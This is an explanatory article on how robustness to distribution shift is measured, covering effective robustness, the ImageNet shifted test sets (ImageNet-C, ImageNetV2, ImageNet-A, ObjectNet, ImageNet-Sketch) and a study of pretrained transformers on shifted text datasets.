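# Benchmarks for robustness to distribution shift in vision and language, and whether gains transfer between them

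## What distribution shift is and how robustness to it is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later tested or used on. A model trained to recognise dogs in photographs may have to recognise them in cartoons, and one trained to judge film reviews may have to judge reviews of kitchen equipment. Accuracy usually drops under such a shift. The size of the drop varies widely between models and between kinds of shift, and a model is considered robust if its accuracy drops little.

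Researchers have built many test sets to measure the performance lost under distribution shift and many training methods to reduce that loss. No collection of test sets can cover every condition a model will meet, so a gain on one is much more useful if it comes with gains on others. Experiments can test whether it does, but the answer depends partly on what researchers choose to measure.

### Classifiers, ImageNet and the two kinds of test set

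A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "whippet" for a photograph or "negative" for a restaurant review. It learns from labelled training examples. Researchers then measure its accuracy, the percentage of labels it gets right, on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in training.

Most of the image experiments start from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The version in common use comes from an annual competition (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). It has 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds, and since 2012 it has had 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs. The organisers collected candidates from Flickr and other search engines, using queries in several languages, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical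 Turk to check that each picture showed the intended category. They also checked 1,500 of the test photographs by hand and found five wrong labels. They keep the test labels secret, so "ImageNet accuracy" in research papers usually means accuracy on the validation photographs.

A procedure for collecting labelled photographs defines a distribution, the endless supply of such photographs that it could in principle yield. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) call the distribution that supplied the training data in-distribution (ID) and any other test distribution out-of-distribution (OOD). The ImageNet validation set is an ID test set for a model trained on ImageNet. A high score on it is good evidence that the model will do well on new photographs from the same source, but does not guarantee that it will do well on photographs from elsewhere.

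### Synthetic and natural shift

Researchers can make an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set either by altering existing test examples, which gives a synthetic shift, or by collecting different examples and leaving them unaltered, which gives a natural shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction for images, and it works equally well for text.

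Adding blur or simulated fog to an ImageNet photograph of a whippet creates a synthetic shift, because the image becomes harder to recognize but its correct label is still "whippet". Typing errors are the equivalent in text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) includes a restaurant review that begins "The food was terrible". Randomly swapping and deleting letters turns "food" into "fodo" and "worse" into "wrse", but the review is still negative.

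ImageNet-R is a good example of natural shift in images. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) describes this test set as renditions of ImageNet classes: art, cartoons, sketches and sculpture. The shift comes from using different kinds of images, not from altering them. For text, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on reviews of restaurants with one cuisine and tested it on reviews of restaurants with another in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*.

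Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and control. An experimenter can apply the same blur to any photograph, at any strength, and know that nothing else has changed. Natural shifts are closer to the data a model receives in use, but several things may change at once. The new examples might be harder for anyone, or their labellers might have worked differently, and a drop in accuracy would then be weak evidence that the model lacks robustness.

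In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) started from SQuAD, a dataset in which a model reads a Wikipedia passage and picks out the words that answer a question. They used nearly the same procedure to write questions on new Wikipedia passages, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, then tested more than 100 existing models. They scored the models by F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. The models scored about as well on the new Wikipedia passages as before, so the new procedure did not itself cause any loss. Their scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their scores fell by only 0.1,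 2.9 and 3.0 points respectively. The models are old now, but the design is still good because the human scores make it hard to blame the drops on bad or unusually difficult questions.

### Shifted accuracy and the generalisation gap

The simplest measure of robustness is shifted accuracy, the percentage of the shifted test set that the model gets right. It is the measure that matters to someone choosing a model for the new conditions. But it doesn't separate robustness from general accuracy, since a better classifier tends to score higher on every test set, shifted or not. The generalisation gap (ID accuracy minus shifted accuracy) is meant to correct for this by measuring only the drop in accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues use "generalisation gap" in this sense, but in the SQuAD study it means the error that comes from testing on a finite sample.

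Accuracy on the shifted test set and the gap between standard and shifted accuracy can rank models differently. In a hypothetical example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

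Real models come close to this pattern. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) asked language models to sort 500 voice assistant requests into 60 categories, then repeated the test with typing errors added to the requests. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 71.8% on the clean requests and dropped 11.7 points with the errors, to about 60.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.4% and dropped 1.3 points, to about 61.1%. The final scores differ by about five requests, based on a single random draw of errors. Qwen2.5 therefore looks much more robust when measured by the drop in accuracy, even though the two models are about equally accurate on the requests with errors.

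The gap is not the right measure of robustness, because a model can have a small gap simply by performing poorly on both test sets. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes scores about 0.1% on any test set with those classes, so its gap is zero. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction, faces the same problem, since a weak predictor may lose little under shift only because it performed poorly to begin with. It therefore reports two scores, one against a deliberately naive predictor and one against the same model trained without the shift. In image classification, the usual approach is to compare a model's drop in accuracy with the drop one should have expected.

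### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is accuracy on the shifted test set beyond what ordinary models with the same ID accuracy reach. Taori and colleagues define it for a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is a function that turns an ID accuracy into an expected shifted accuracy.

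To get $\beta$, they tested 78 standard models on both sets, plotted one accuracy against the other and fitted a straight line. Standard models are trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set with no robustness intervention, which is a change in training, data or architecture intended to improve accuracy under shift. A model on the line has $\rho = 0$, and a model above it is more accurate under shift than expected from its ID accuracy.

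The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line in raw percentages would sooner or later leave the possible range. The logit, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, stretches both ends of the scale out to infinity. It also makes gains near the top count for more: the step from 50% to 51% is 0.04 on the logit scale, and the step from 98% to 99% is 0.70. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the whole function as

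$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b)$$

where $w$ is the slope of the line, $b$ its intercept, and expit the inverse of the logit, which turns the result back into an accuracy.

As an invented example, suppose the fitted line has slope 1 and intercept −0.5, and a model has an ID accuracy of 76%. The logit of 0.76 is about 1.15. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.65, which expit converts to a predicted accuracy of 65.8% on the shifted set. If the model scores 70% there, its effective robustness is about 4.2 points. The table shows other models evaluated against the same invented line.

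| Model | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap (points) | Prediction of the line | $\rho$ (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model just described | 76% | 70% | 6 | 65.8% | +4.2 |
| 80% model of Taori and colleagues | 80% | 75% | 5 | 70.8% | +4.2 |
| 90% model from the same pair | 90% | 76% | 14 | 84.5% | −8.5 |
| Strong ordinary model | 90% | 84.5% | 5.5 | 84.5% | 0 |
| Very weak ordinary model | 5% | 3.1% | 1.9 | 3.1% | 0 |

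The last two rows show why the gap is a misleading measure of robustness. Both models sit exactly on the line and have no special robustness, yet their gaps are smaller than that of the 76% model, which does have it. The result for the original pair hardly depends on the invented numbers, because the 80% model has the higher $\rho$ under any line that rises by more than one point between 80% and 90%.

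The measure depends on which models are used to fit the line and which test set counts as ID. This isn't a problem when all the models were trained on the same data. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the test set was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to look robust when the supposed ID test set does not match its training data, because its score there is low and the line therefore predicts a low score under shift.

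Recent papers do not all define "effective robustness" the same way. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* uses the term for OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. This ratio needs no fitted line, but like the gap, it improves with ID accuracy even among ordinary models. On the invented line, it is 0.87 for a model with 76% ID accuracy and 0.94 for one with 90%.

### Relative robustness, and why a method needs both

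Effective robustness describes a finished model. To judge a method, one also has to compare the model with what it would have been without the method. Taori and colleagues call this relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model that results from applying a robustness intervention to $f$, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

which is just the change in shifted accuracy.

A useful robustness intervention has both $\rho$ and $\tau$ above zero. Suppose a method takes an ordinary model on the invented line from 76% ID accuracy and 65.8% shifted accuracy to 60% and 58%. The line predicts only 47.6% shifted accuracy for a model with 60% ID accuracy, so $\rho$ is 10.4 points. But $\tau$ is −7.8 points, and the method made the model worse on both test sets. Now suppose another method brings the same original model to 80% and 70.8%. Here $\tau$ is about 5 points, so the model is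 better, but $\rho$ is zero. Any other way of gaining those four points of ID accuracy should raise shifted accuracy by the same amount.

Some adversarially trained models, which learn from images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors, have a high $\rho$ and a negative $\tau$. Taori and colleagues tested such models on short runs of near-identical video frames, scoring each run by its worst frame. On one of these video sets, versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image model, averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness ($\rho$) and −8.5 points of relative robustness ($\tau$).

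### Three meanings of "do gains transfer?"

With these measures, the question of whether gains on one shifted test set transfer to another becomes at least three questions. People often answer one and draw conclusions about another.

One way to compare two test sets is to check whether they rank models in the same order, which requires only each model's score on both sets. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found that models ranked in almost exactly the same order on a newly collected ImageNet test set as on the original. Such agreement is useful for choosing between existing models, but it may only reflect that good classifiers do well on any test set.

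To find out whether a new training method that helps on one test set also helps on the other, a developer can apply it and compute $\rho$ and $\tau$ on both. Similar model rankings on the two test sets don't show that the method's gains transfer, because ordinary models differ mainly in ID accuracy, which moves them along the line on every test set together. Training on blurred photographs, by contrast, might lift a model above the line for blurred photographs and do nothing for cartoons. Taori and colleagues tested for transfer between altered and unaltered images and found little or none in most cases.

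*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models' scores on two shifted sets still correlate once in-distribution (ID) accuracy is held fixed. It uses partial correlation, the correlation that remains after removing from both scores the part that ID accuracy predicts.

Two test sets can rank models in the same order even when the models that beat their predicted scores on one set fall short on the other. Suppose ID accuracy predicts that three models will score 60%, 70% and 80% on a set of sketches, and 50%, 60% and 70% on a set of blurred photographs. The models actually score 61%, 69% and 81% on the sketches, and 49%, 61% and 69% on the photographs. Both sets rank the models in the same order, but the differences between actual and predicted scores are +1, −1 and +1 points on the sketches and −1, +1 and −1 points on the photographs.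 After controlling for ID accuracy, the correlation between the two sets is therefore perfectly negative.

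## How the first shifted test sets for ImageNet were built

In 2019 researchers released five shifted test sets for ImageNet classifiers: ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. Each set shares some or all of its categories with ImageNet, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on it without further training. But they built the sets in very different ways, so a ten-point drop in accuracy on one can mean something quite different from the same drop on another.

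### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, kept ImageNet's validation photographs and their labels and damaged the pictures. They wrote programs for 15 kinds of damage, which they call corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
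- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each program has five severity levels, from barely noticeable damage to damage that ruins the photograph. That gives 75 altered versions of each of 50,000 photographs, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the programs also vary the damage within a severity level, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next.

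Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning and discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions, because a model trained on those would look more robust than it is. Earlier experiments had found that fine-tuning a model on one type of blur was not enough to make it cope with other blurs.

The score needs some explanation. Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. For a model $f$ and a corruption $c$, the corruption error is

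$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50 scored 80 on Gaussian noise. The table shows how such a score could arise. The clean error rates are real, and the others are invented to give the published result.

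| Model | Clean error | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of the five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 70% | 82% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 440 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 83% | 89% | 352 |

The corruption error is 352/440, or 80%, which means that ResNet-50 makes four mistakes in this example for every five of AlexNet's. This ratio is different from ResNet-50's error rate on the noisy images, which is about 70%.

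A second score, relative mCE, measures only the error that the corruption adds. It subtracts the clean error from each of the five error rates before dividing the model's sum by AlexNet's. In the example, AlexNet's sum falls to 222.5 and ResNet-50's to 232.5, for a relative corruption error of 104.5%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images but loses slightly more accuracy to the noise. Relative mCE is a rescaled generalisation gap and, like that gap, favours weak models.

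The real averages resemble the example. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better architectures had barely changed robustness to corruption in itself, and that the newer models did better mainly because they were more accurate in general. Some networks improved on both measures. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8). The much larger ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

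Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image has some compression damage on top of its named corruption, which affects comparisons with other test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore tested most corruptions twice, once with the released files and once with corruptions applied in memory, without saving the images. Among models with robustness interventions or extra training data, the correlation between effective robustness to brightness changes and effective robustness on ObjectNet was 0.48 with the released files and 0.11 in memory. These two results would lead to different conclusions about whether gains transfer, though compression may not explain the whole difference, because Taori and colleagues wrote their own programs for the in-memory versions.

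ImageNet-C also uses the same labels as the original validation photographs. *Are we done with ImageNet?* collected new labels for those photographs with a more careful procedure, and found that the recent gains of ImageNet classifiers were substantially smaller when measured with the new labels.

### ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 was intended to have no distribution shift from the original ImageNet validation set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues repeated the process that had produced that set. They collected Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48. The workers read a definition of the category and selected the images that belonged to it. The final set has 10,000 photographs, ten for each category.

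Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance cannot explain this, because with 10,000 photographs the 95% margin of error is about one point. A more worrying possibility was overfitting to the test set. Researchers had spent years comparing models on the same validation photographs, and might have ended up with models that suited those photographs in particular. Later models would then gain less on new photographs than on old ones. In fact they gained slightly more. The fitted line, in percentage points, was

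$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{orig}} - 20.2$$

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were somehow harder to classify, but they could not rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on them by the same amount.

#### Selection frequency

The best predictor of a photograph's difficulty that the researchers found was selection frequency, the share of workers who selected the photograph as an example of its category. They could measure it for both old and new photographs because they had mixed some of the original validation photographs into the grids shown to workers. They then drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed mislabeled photographs from each by hand.

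| Version | How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MatchedFrequency | To match the original validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | At random from images with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

"ImageNetV2" normally means MatchedFrequency, the version whose photographs were chosen to match the selection frequencies of the original validation set in each class. Selection frequency is the share of annotators who said a photograph showed its labelled class. If 40% of the original goldfish photographs had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range too. The new photographs averaged 0.73 and the originals 0.71, so by this measure the new ones should have been no harder. Accuracy differed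 by 14 points between versions of ImageNetV2 that chose different correctly labelled photographs, about the same as the spread among all the convolutional networks tested that came after AlexNet.

#### The dispute over the size of the drop

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching was flawed because Recht and colleagues had about ten workers' answers for each image, which makes selection frequency a noisy measurement. They compare the problem to matching a pile of rigged coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. After ten flips each, about one fair coin in a thousand will have landed heads every time. Those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

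Many of the candidate photographs from Flickr are unclear, so one that eight out of ten workers select would probably score lower if more workers judged it. An original ImageNet photograph with the same score would more likely score higher, because it had already passed a filter. Matching photographs by score therefore tends to replace clearer ImageNet photographs with less clear ones from Flickr.

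A simple model in the paper shows how the error depends on the number of workers. Suppose the true selection frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution, $p_{\mathrm{flickr}}$, and those of the ImageNet photographs a Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution, $p_1$, which lies somewhat higher. With $n$ workers per image, the matched set follows the mixture

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{flickr}}(s)$$

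With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 71% of the mixture follows the ImageNet distribution and 29% follows the candidate pool. With 40 workers, the ImageNet share rises to 91%, but it never reaches 100%, however many workers are added.

Engstrom and colleagues then measured selection frequency again, with 40 new workers per image. The original photographs averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, which had appeared to lead by two points, now trailed by 4.5. Better pay and screening could explain why both figures rose, but they should not have favored either set, because the workers could not tell which set an image came from. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching with only five of the original workers' answers per image. The accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise were the cause.

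They estimated how large the drop would have been with proper matching. Reweighting the new photographs by the new measurements reduced the drop from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 5.7. Correcting for the remaining noise reduced it further, to 4.6 with the jackknife, a standard method, and to 3.6 ± 1.5 with an explicit statistical model of the noise. The lowest figure depends on the form of that model, but reweighting alone removed about half of the drop. Differences between workers, some of whom select images more freely than others, might account for more of it. The slope of the line between old and new accuracy also fell, to 1.01 ± 0.09, so there was no longer clear evidence that later models had gained more on the new photographs than on the old.

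The models scored lower on the 10,000 photographs largely because the photographs were less clear, to crowd workers as well. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested whether this excused the models in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by checking whether five trained people also found the photographs harder to classify. The five were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every model was less accurate on ImageNetV2. On the 590 categories that are objects, human accuracy was 4 points above the best model's on ImageNet and 10 points above it on ImageNetV2.

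Both findings can be right. Noisy matching probably let in photographs that crowd workers often did not select, and people who had learned the categories could still label them. ImageNetV2 is therefore some evidence that the models of 2020 were more sensitive than trained people to a modest change in how clear the photographs were, but poor evidence that models fail when the data has not changed.

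### ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A by adversarial filtering, which means discarding the examples that an existing model can already solve. They chose 200 ImageNet categories distinct enough that taking one for another would be a serious mistake, such as labelling a Persian cat a candle, unlike mixing up two breeds of terrier. They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each. If either model got any crop right, or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence, they deleted the photograph. They also capped each type of confusion, such as lynx for Persian cat, at 15 images, and picked clear photographs from the rest by hand.

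"Natural Adversarial Examples" started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies for ImageNet-A. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, and the cap on repeats of the same misclassification left 1,452. The paper used 80 of these. The full test set has 7,500 unaltered photographs.

Ordinary classifiers get 90% or more on normal photographs of these 200 categories. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2%, so the failures are not specific to the two models that were used. The photographs are still recognisable to people, whose accuracy the researchers estimated at around 90%. Many of the errors seem to come from backgrounds and textures. For instance, classifiers tended to predict "hummingbird" when a photograph contained a hummingbird feeder.

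The usual remedies did little to improve ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A. The best data augmentation brought it to 7.3%, and pretraining on about ten times as many images brought it to 11.4%. When fine-tuned on 80% of ImageNet-A, the model still scored below 2% on the other 20%. Newer architectures did much better. A 152-layer Res2Net scored 22.4%, and DeiT-base, an early vision transformer, scored 28.2%.

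Those gains look less impressive when compared with ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy and found a bend, which they call a knee, at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among the more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, compared with about one on ImageNetV2.

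Simple arithmetic produces the same pattern. Suppose ResNet-50 classifies 90 out of 100 candidate photographs correctly, and the filter keeps the other ten. A better model that gets the same 90 right and one more gains one point on the full pool but ten points on the filtered set. A weaker model that fails on those ten photographs and on others as well scores zero on the filtered set, however much weaker it is. Real models' errors are not so neatly nested, but the example shows why a small general improvement can look much larger on a filtered test.

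The same thing happened in language with Swag, an adversarially filtered test of commonsense inference. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues take both cases as evidence that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the kind of model that existed at the time. ImageNet-A did expose weaknesses that many networks shared, but a large gain on it by a model more accurate than ResNet-50 is weak evidence of improved robustness. A single straight line also cannot predict the expected score, so Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side of the knee.

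### ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch

A cow in a photograph is usually standing in a green field, and a classifier can learn to recognise the field instead of the cow. To remove such cues from ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers use a phone app to photograph everyday objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the set has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, and leading models scored about 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet. ImageNet classifiers are scored only on the 113 categories that are also in ImageNet.

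Part of the drop arose because an ObjectNet picture shows a whole scene, while its label names one object. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects and tested the models on only the contents. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that this brought accuracy about 10 points above the published results. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) puts the gain at 10 to 15 points, or 20 to 30 compared with Borji's own runs on the full scenes, which had scored lower than the published ones. Even a 25-point gain over the best published results would not have closed the gap to ImageNet. Borji also pointed to possible problems with the labels, but Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remained after allowing for them.

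ImageNet-Sketch replaces photographs with sketches. Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) because they were concerned that image classifiers rely more on colour and texture than on overall shape. They collected sketch-like images for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, about as many in total as there are validation photographs. Sketches were new to models trained on ImageNet because its labellers had been instructed to avoid drawings and paintings.

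AlexNet got only 12.0% of the sketches right, and Wang and colleagues' training method raised this to 13.1%. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports a larger gain, from 10.3% to 18.1%, for an AlexNet trained on images with textures scrambled by random filters. Sketch scores are harder to interpret for models trained on other data, which may well have included drawings.

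### The five test sets side by side

| Test set | Source of the shift | Size | Classes | Known flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C | Programs add 15 corruptions, at 5 severities, to the validation photographs | 3.75 million images, from 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | JPEG compression on top of every corruption; inherits errors in the validation labels |
| ImageNetV2 | New Flickr photographs, from a repeat of the original process | 10,000 | 1,000 | Noisy matching made the photographs less clear than intended |
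| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 7,500 | 200 | Difficulty tied to one model, so later models improve very fast |
| ObjectNet | New photographs with varied background, rotation and viewpoint | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 are in ImageNet | Whole scenes with a label for one object; possible label errors |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketch-like images in place of photographs | About 50,000 | 1,000 | Not a clear test of unfamiliar images for models whose training data include drawings |

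## Pretrained transformers tested on seven shifted text datasets

Until about 2020, researchers mostly tested language models on text from the same source as the training data. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues rearranged seven existing datasets so that the training and test text came from different sources. They wanted to know whether BERT and similar models, which had outperformed older ones on ordinary tests, also lost less accuracy under this shift.

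The study tested 13 models. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Most of the other older models used word embeddings, ready-made lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. The embeddings came from word2vec or GloVe. Some models averaged them, while others fed them to a convolutional network (ConvNet), which looks at short runs of words, or to an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and keeps a memory of what came before.

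The newer models were pretrained transformers, networks that relate each word in a text to all the others. BERT's developers pretrained it to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles and books, and users fine-tune it on labelled examples of their own task. The experiments included two sizes of BERT and its variants RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT.

### The seven datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues made the shifts in two ways. Where a dataset recorded the origin of each example, such as a restaurant's cuisine, they split it by that metadata. Otherwise they paired two similar datasets, training on one and testing on the other.

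| Dataset | Task | Sources of text | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive or negative? | Short reviews by experts (paired with IMDb) | Accuracy |
| IMDb | The same | Full-length reviews by ordinary viewers (paired with SST-2) | Accuracy |
| Yelp | Is a restaurant review positive or negative? | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants | Accuracy |
| Amazon | How many stars, from 1 to 5, did a reviewer give? | Five categories of clothing, plus music and films | Accuracy |
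| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | Two sets of captions (Images, MSRvid) and two of news (Headlines, MSRpar) | Pearson correlation with the reference scores |
| ReCoRD | Answer a question about a news article | CNN and Daily Mail | Exact match with the reference answer |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Telephone calls, face-to-face conversations and letters | Accuracy |

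### How much the models lost

On STS-B, where 100 is a perfect correlation, an LSTM with word2vec embeddings fell from 75.7 to 38.3 when trained on Images and tested on MSRvid, while RoBERTa went from 94.2 to 94.3. But RoBERTa lost 15.8 points when trained on Headlines and tested on MSRpar, and BERT Large lost 24.7.

A drop in one direction can be misleading, though, because one test set may be harder than the other. On ReCoRD, every model except RoBERTa lost 7 to 10 points going from CNN to the Daily Mail and gained 4 to 7 points going the other way. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the two test sets differ in difficulty. Averaging the two directions cancels that difference and leaves a loss of about 1.5 points for each of BERT Base, BERT Large, DistilBERT and the older model, DocQA. RoBERTa gains about a third of a point. ReCoRD therefore provides little evidence that pretrained transformers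 in general are more robust.

The same averaging leaves a large difference on the film reviews and STS-B. These figures are the average loss over both directions, worked out from the published scores:

| Model | SST-2 and IMDb | STS-B captions | STS-B news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words | 7 | 38 | 37 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 18 | 39 | 52 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 8 | 37 | 38 |
| ConvNet with word2vec | 6 | 25 | 42 |
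| BERT Base | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| BERT Large | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| RoBERTa | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The film reviews are especially useful because some older models were nearly as accurate as BERT Base on familiar text. Trained and tested on IMDb, the word2vec ConvNet scored 91.0%, the GloVe LSTM 91.3% and BERT Base 91.8%. On SST-2, the same models scored 83.0%, 79.9% and 87.6%. BERT's lead grew from less than a point to 4.6 points over the ConvNet and 7.7 over the LSTM, so higher ID accuracy does not fully explain its advantage under shift.

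Accuracy on Yelp fell very little when the cuisine changed between training and testing. Over all twelve combinations of training and test cuisine, BERT Base and the word2vec LSTM both lost 0.8 points on average, and RoBERTa lost 0.9. The transformers were more accurate than the LSTM but no more robust to the change in cuisine.

BERT Base also did well on MNLI. After training on telephone transcripts, it scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. But the published MNLI results include only transformers, so they can't show that older models would have done worse. The Amazon results cover only BERT Base, which performed well under shifts between men's, women's and baby clothing but poorly under the shift from baby clothing to music.

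### Size, distillation and pretraining data

In earlier work on image classification, larger models tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues did not find this for BERT or ALBERT. BERT Large has about three times as many parameters as BERT Base, but its average loss was at least as large in every column of the table above.

BERT Large still did better than BERT Base on some shifted tests. It was about a point more accurate on both film-review tests and about 13 points better on both ReCoRD tests. It did worse on the news sentences in STS-B, scoring 63.6 on MSRpar against 69.9 for BERT Base, and 71.7 on Headlines against 73.0.

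Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness, but the evidence is mixed. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points going from CNN to the Daily Mail, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base, but it also gained more than BERT Base in the other direction. On MNLI it lost 1 to 2 points, while BERT Base stayed roughly level. On Yelp it had the best average change of any model, a gain of about half a point.

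Their most influential suggestion was that larger and more diverse pretraining data improve robustness, because RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large and had seen ten times as much text. But the two models differ in other ways too. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, dropped one of BERT's two pretraining tasks, used much larger batches and trained for longer. They added the changes in stages, which gives some idea of how much each contributed to ID accuracy:

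| Stage | MNLI | SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT Large | 86.6% | 93.7% |
| New training recipe, on about the same text | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Ten times as much text | 89.3% | 95.6% |
| Five times as many training steps | 90.2% | 96.4% |

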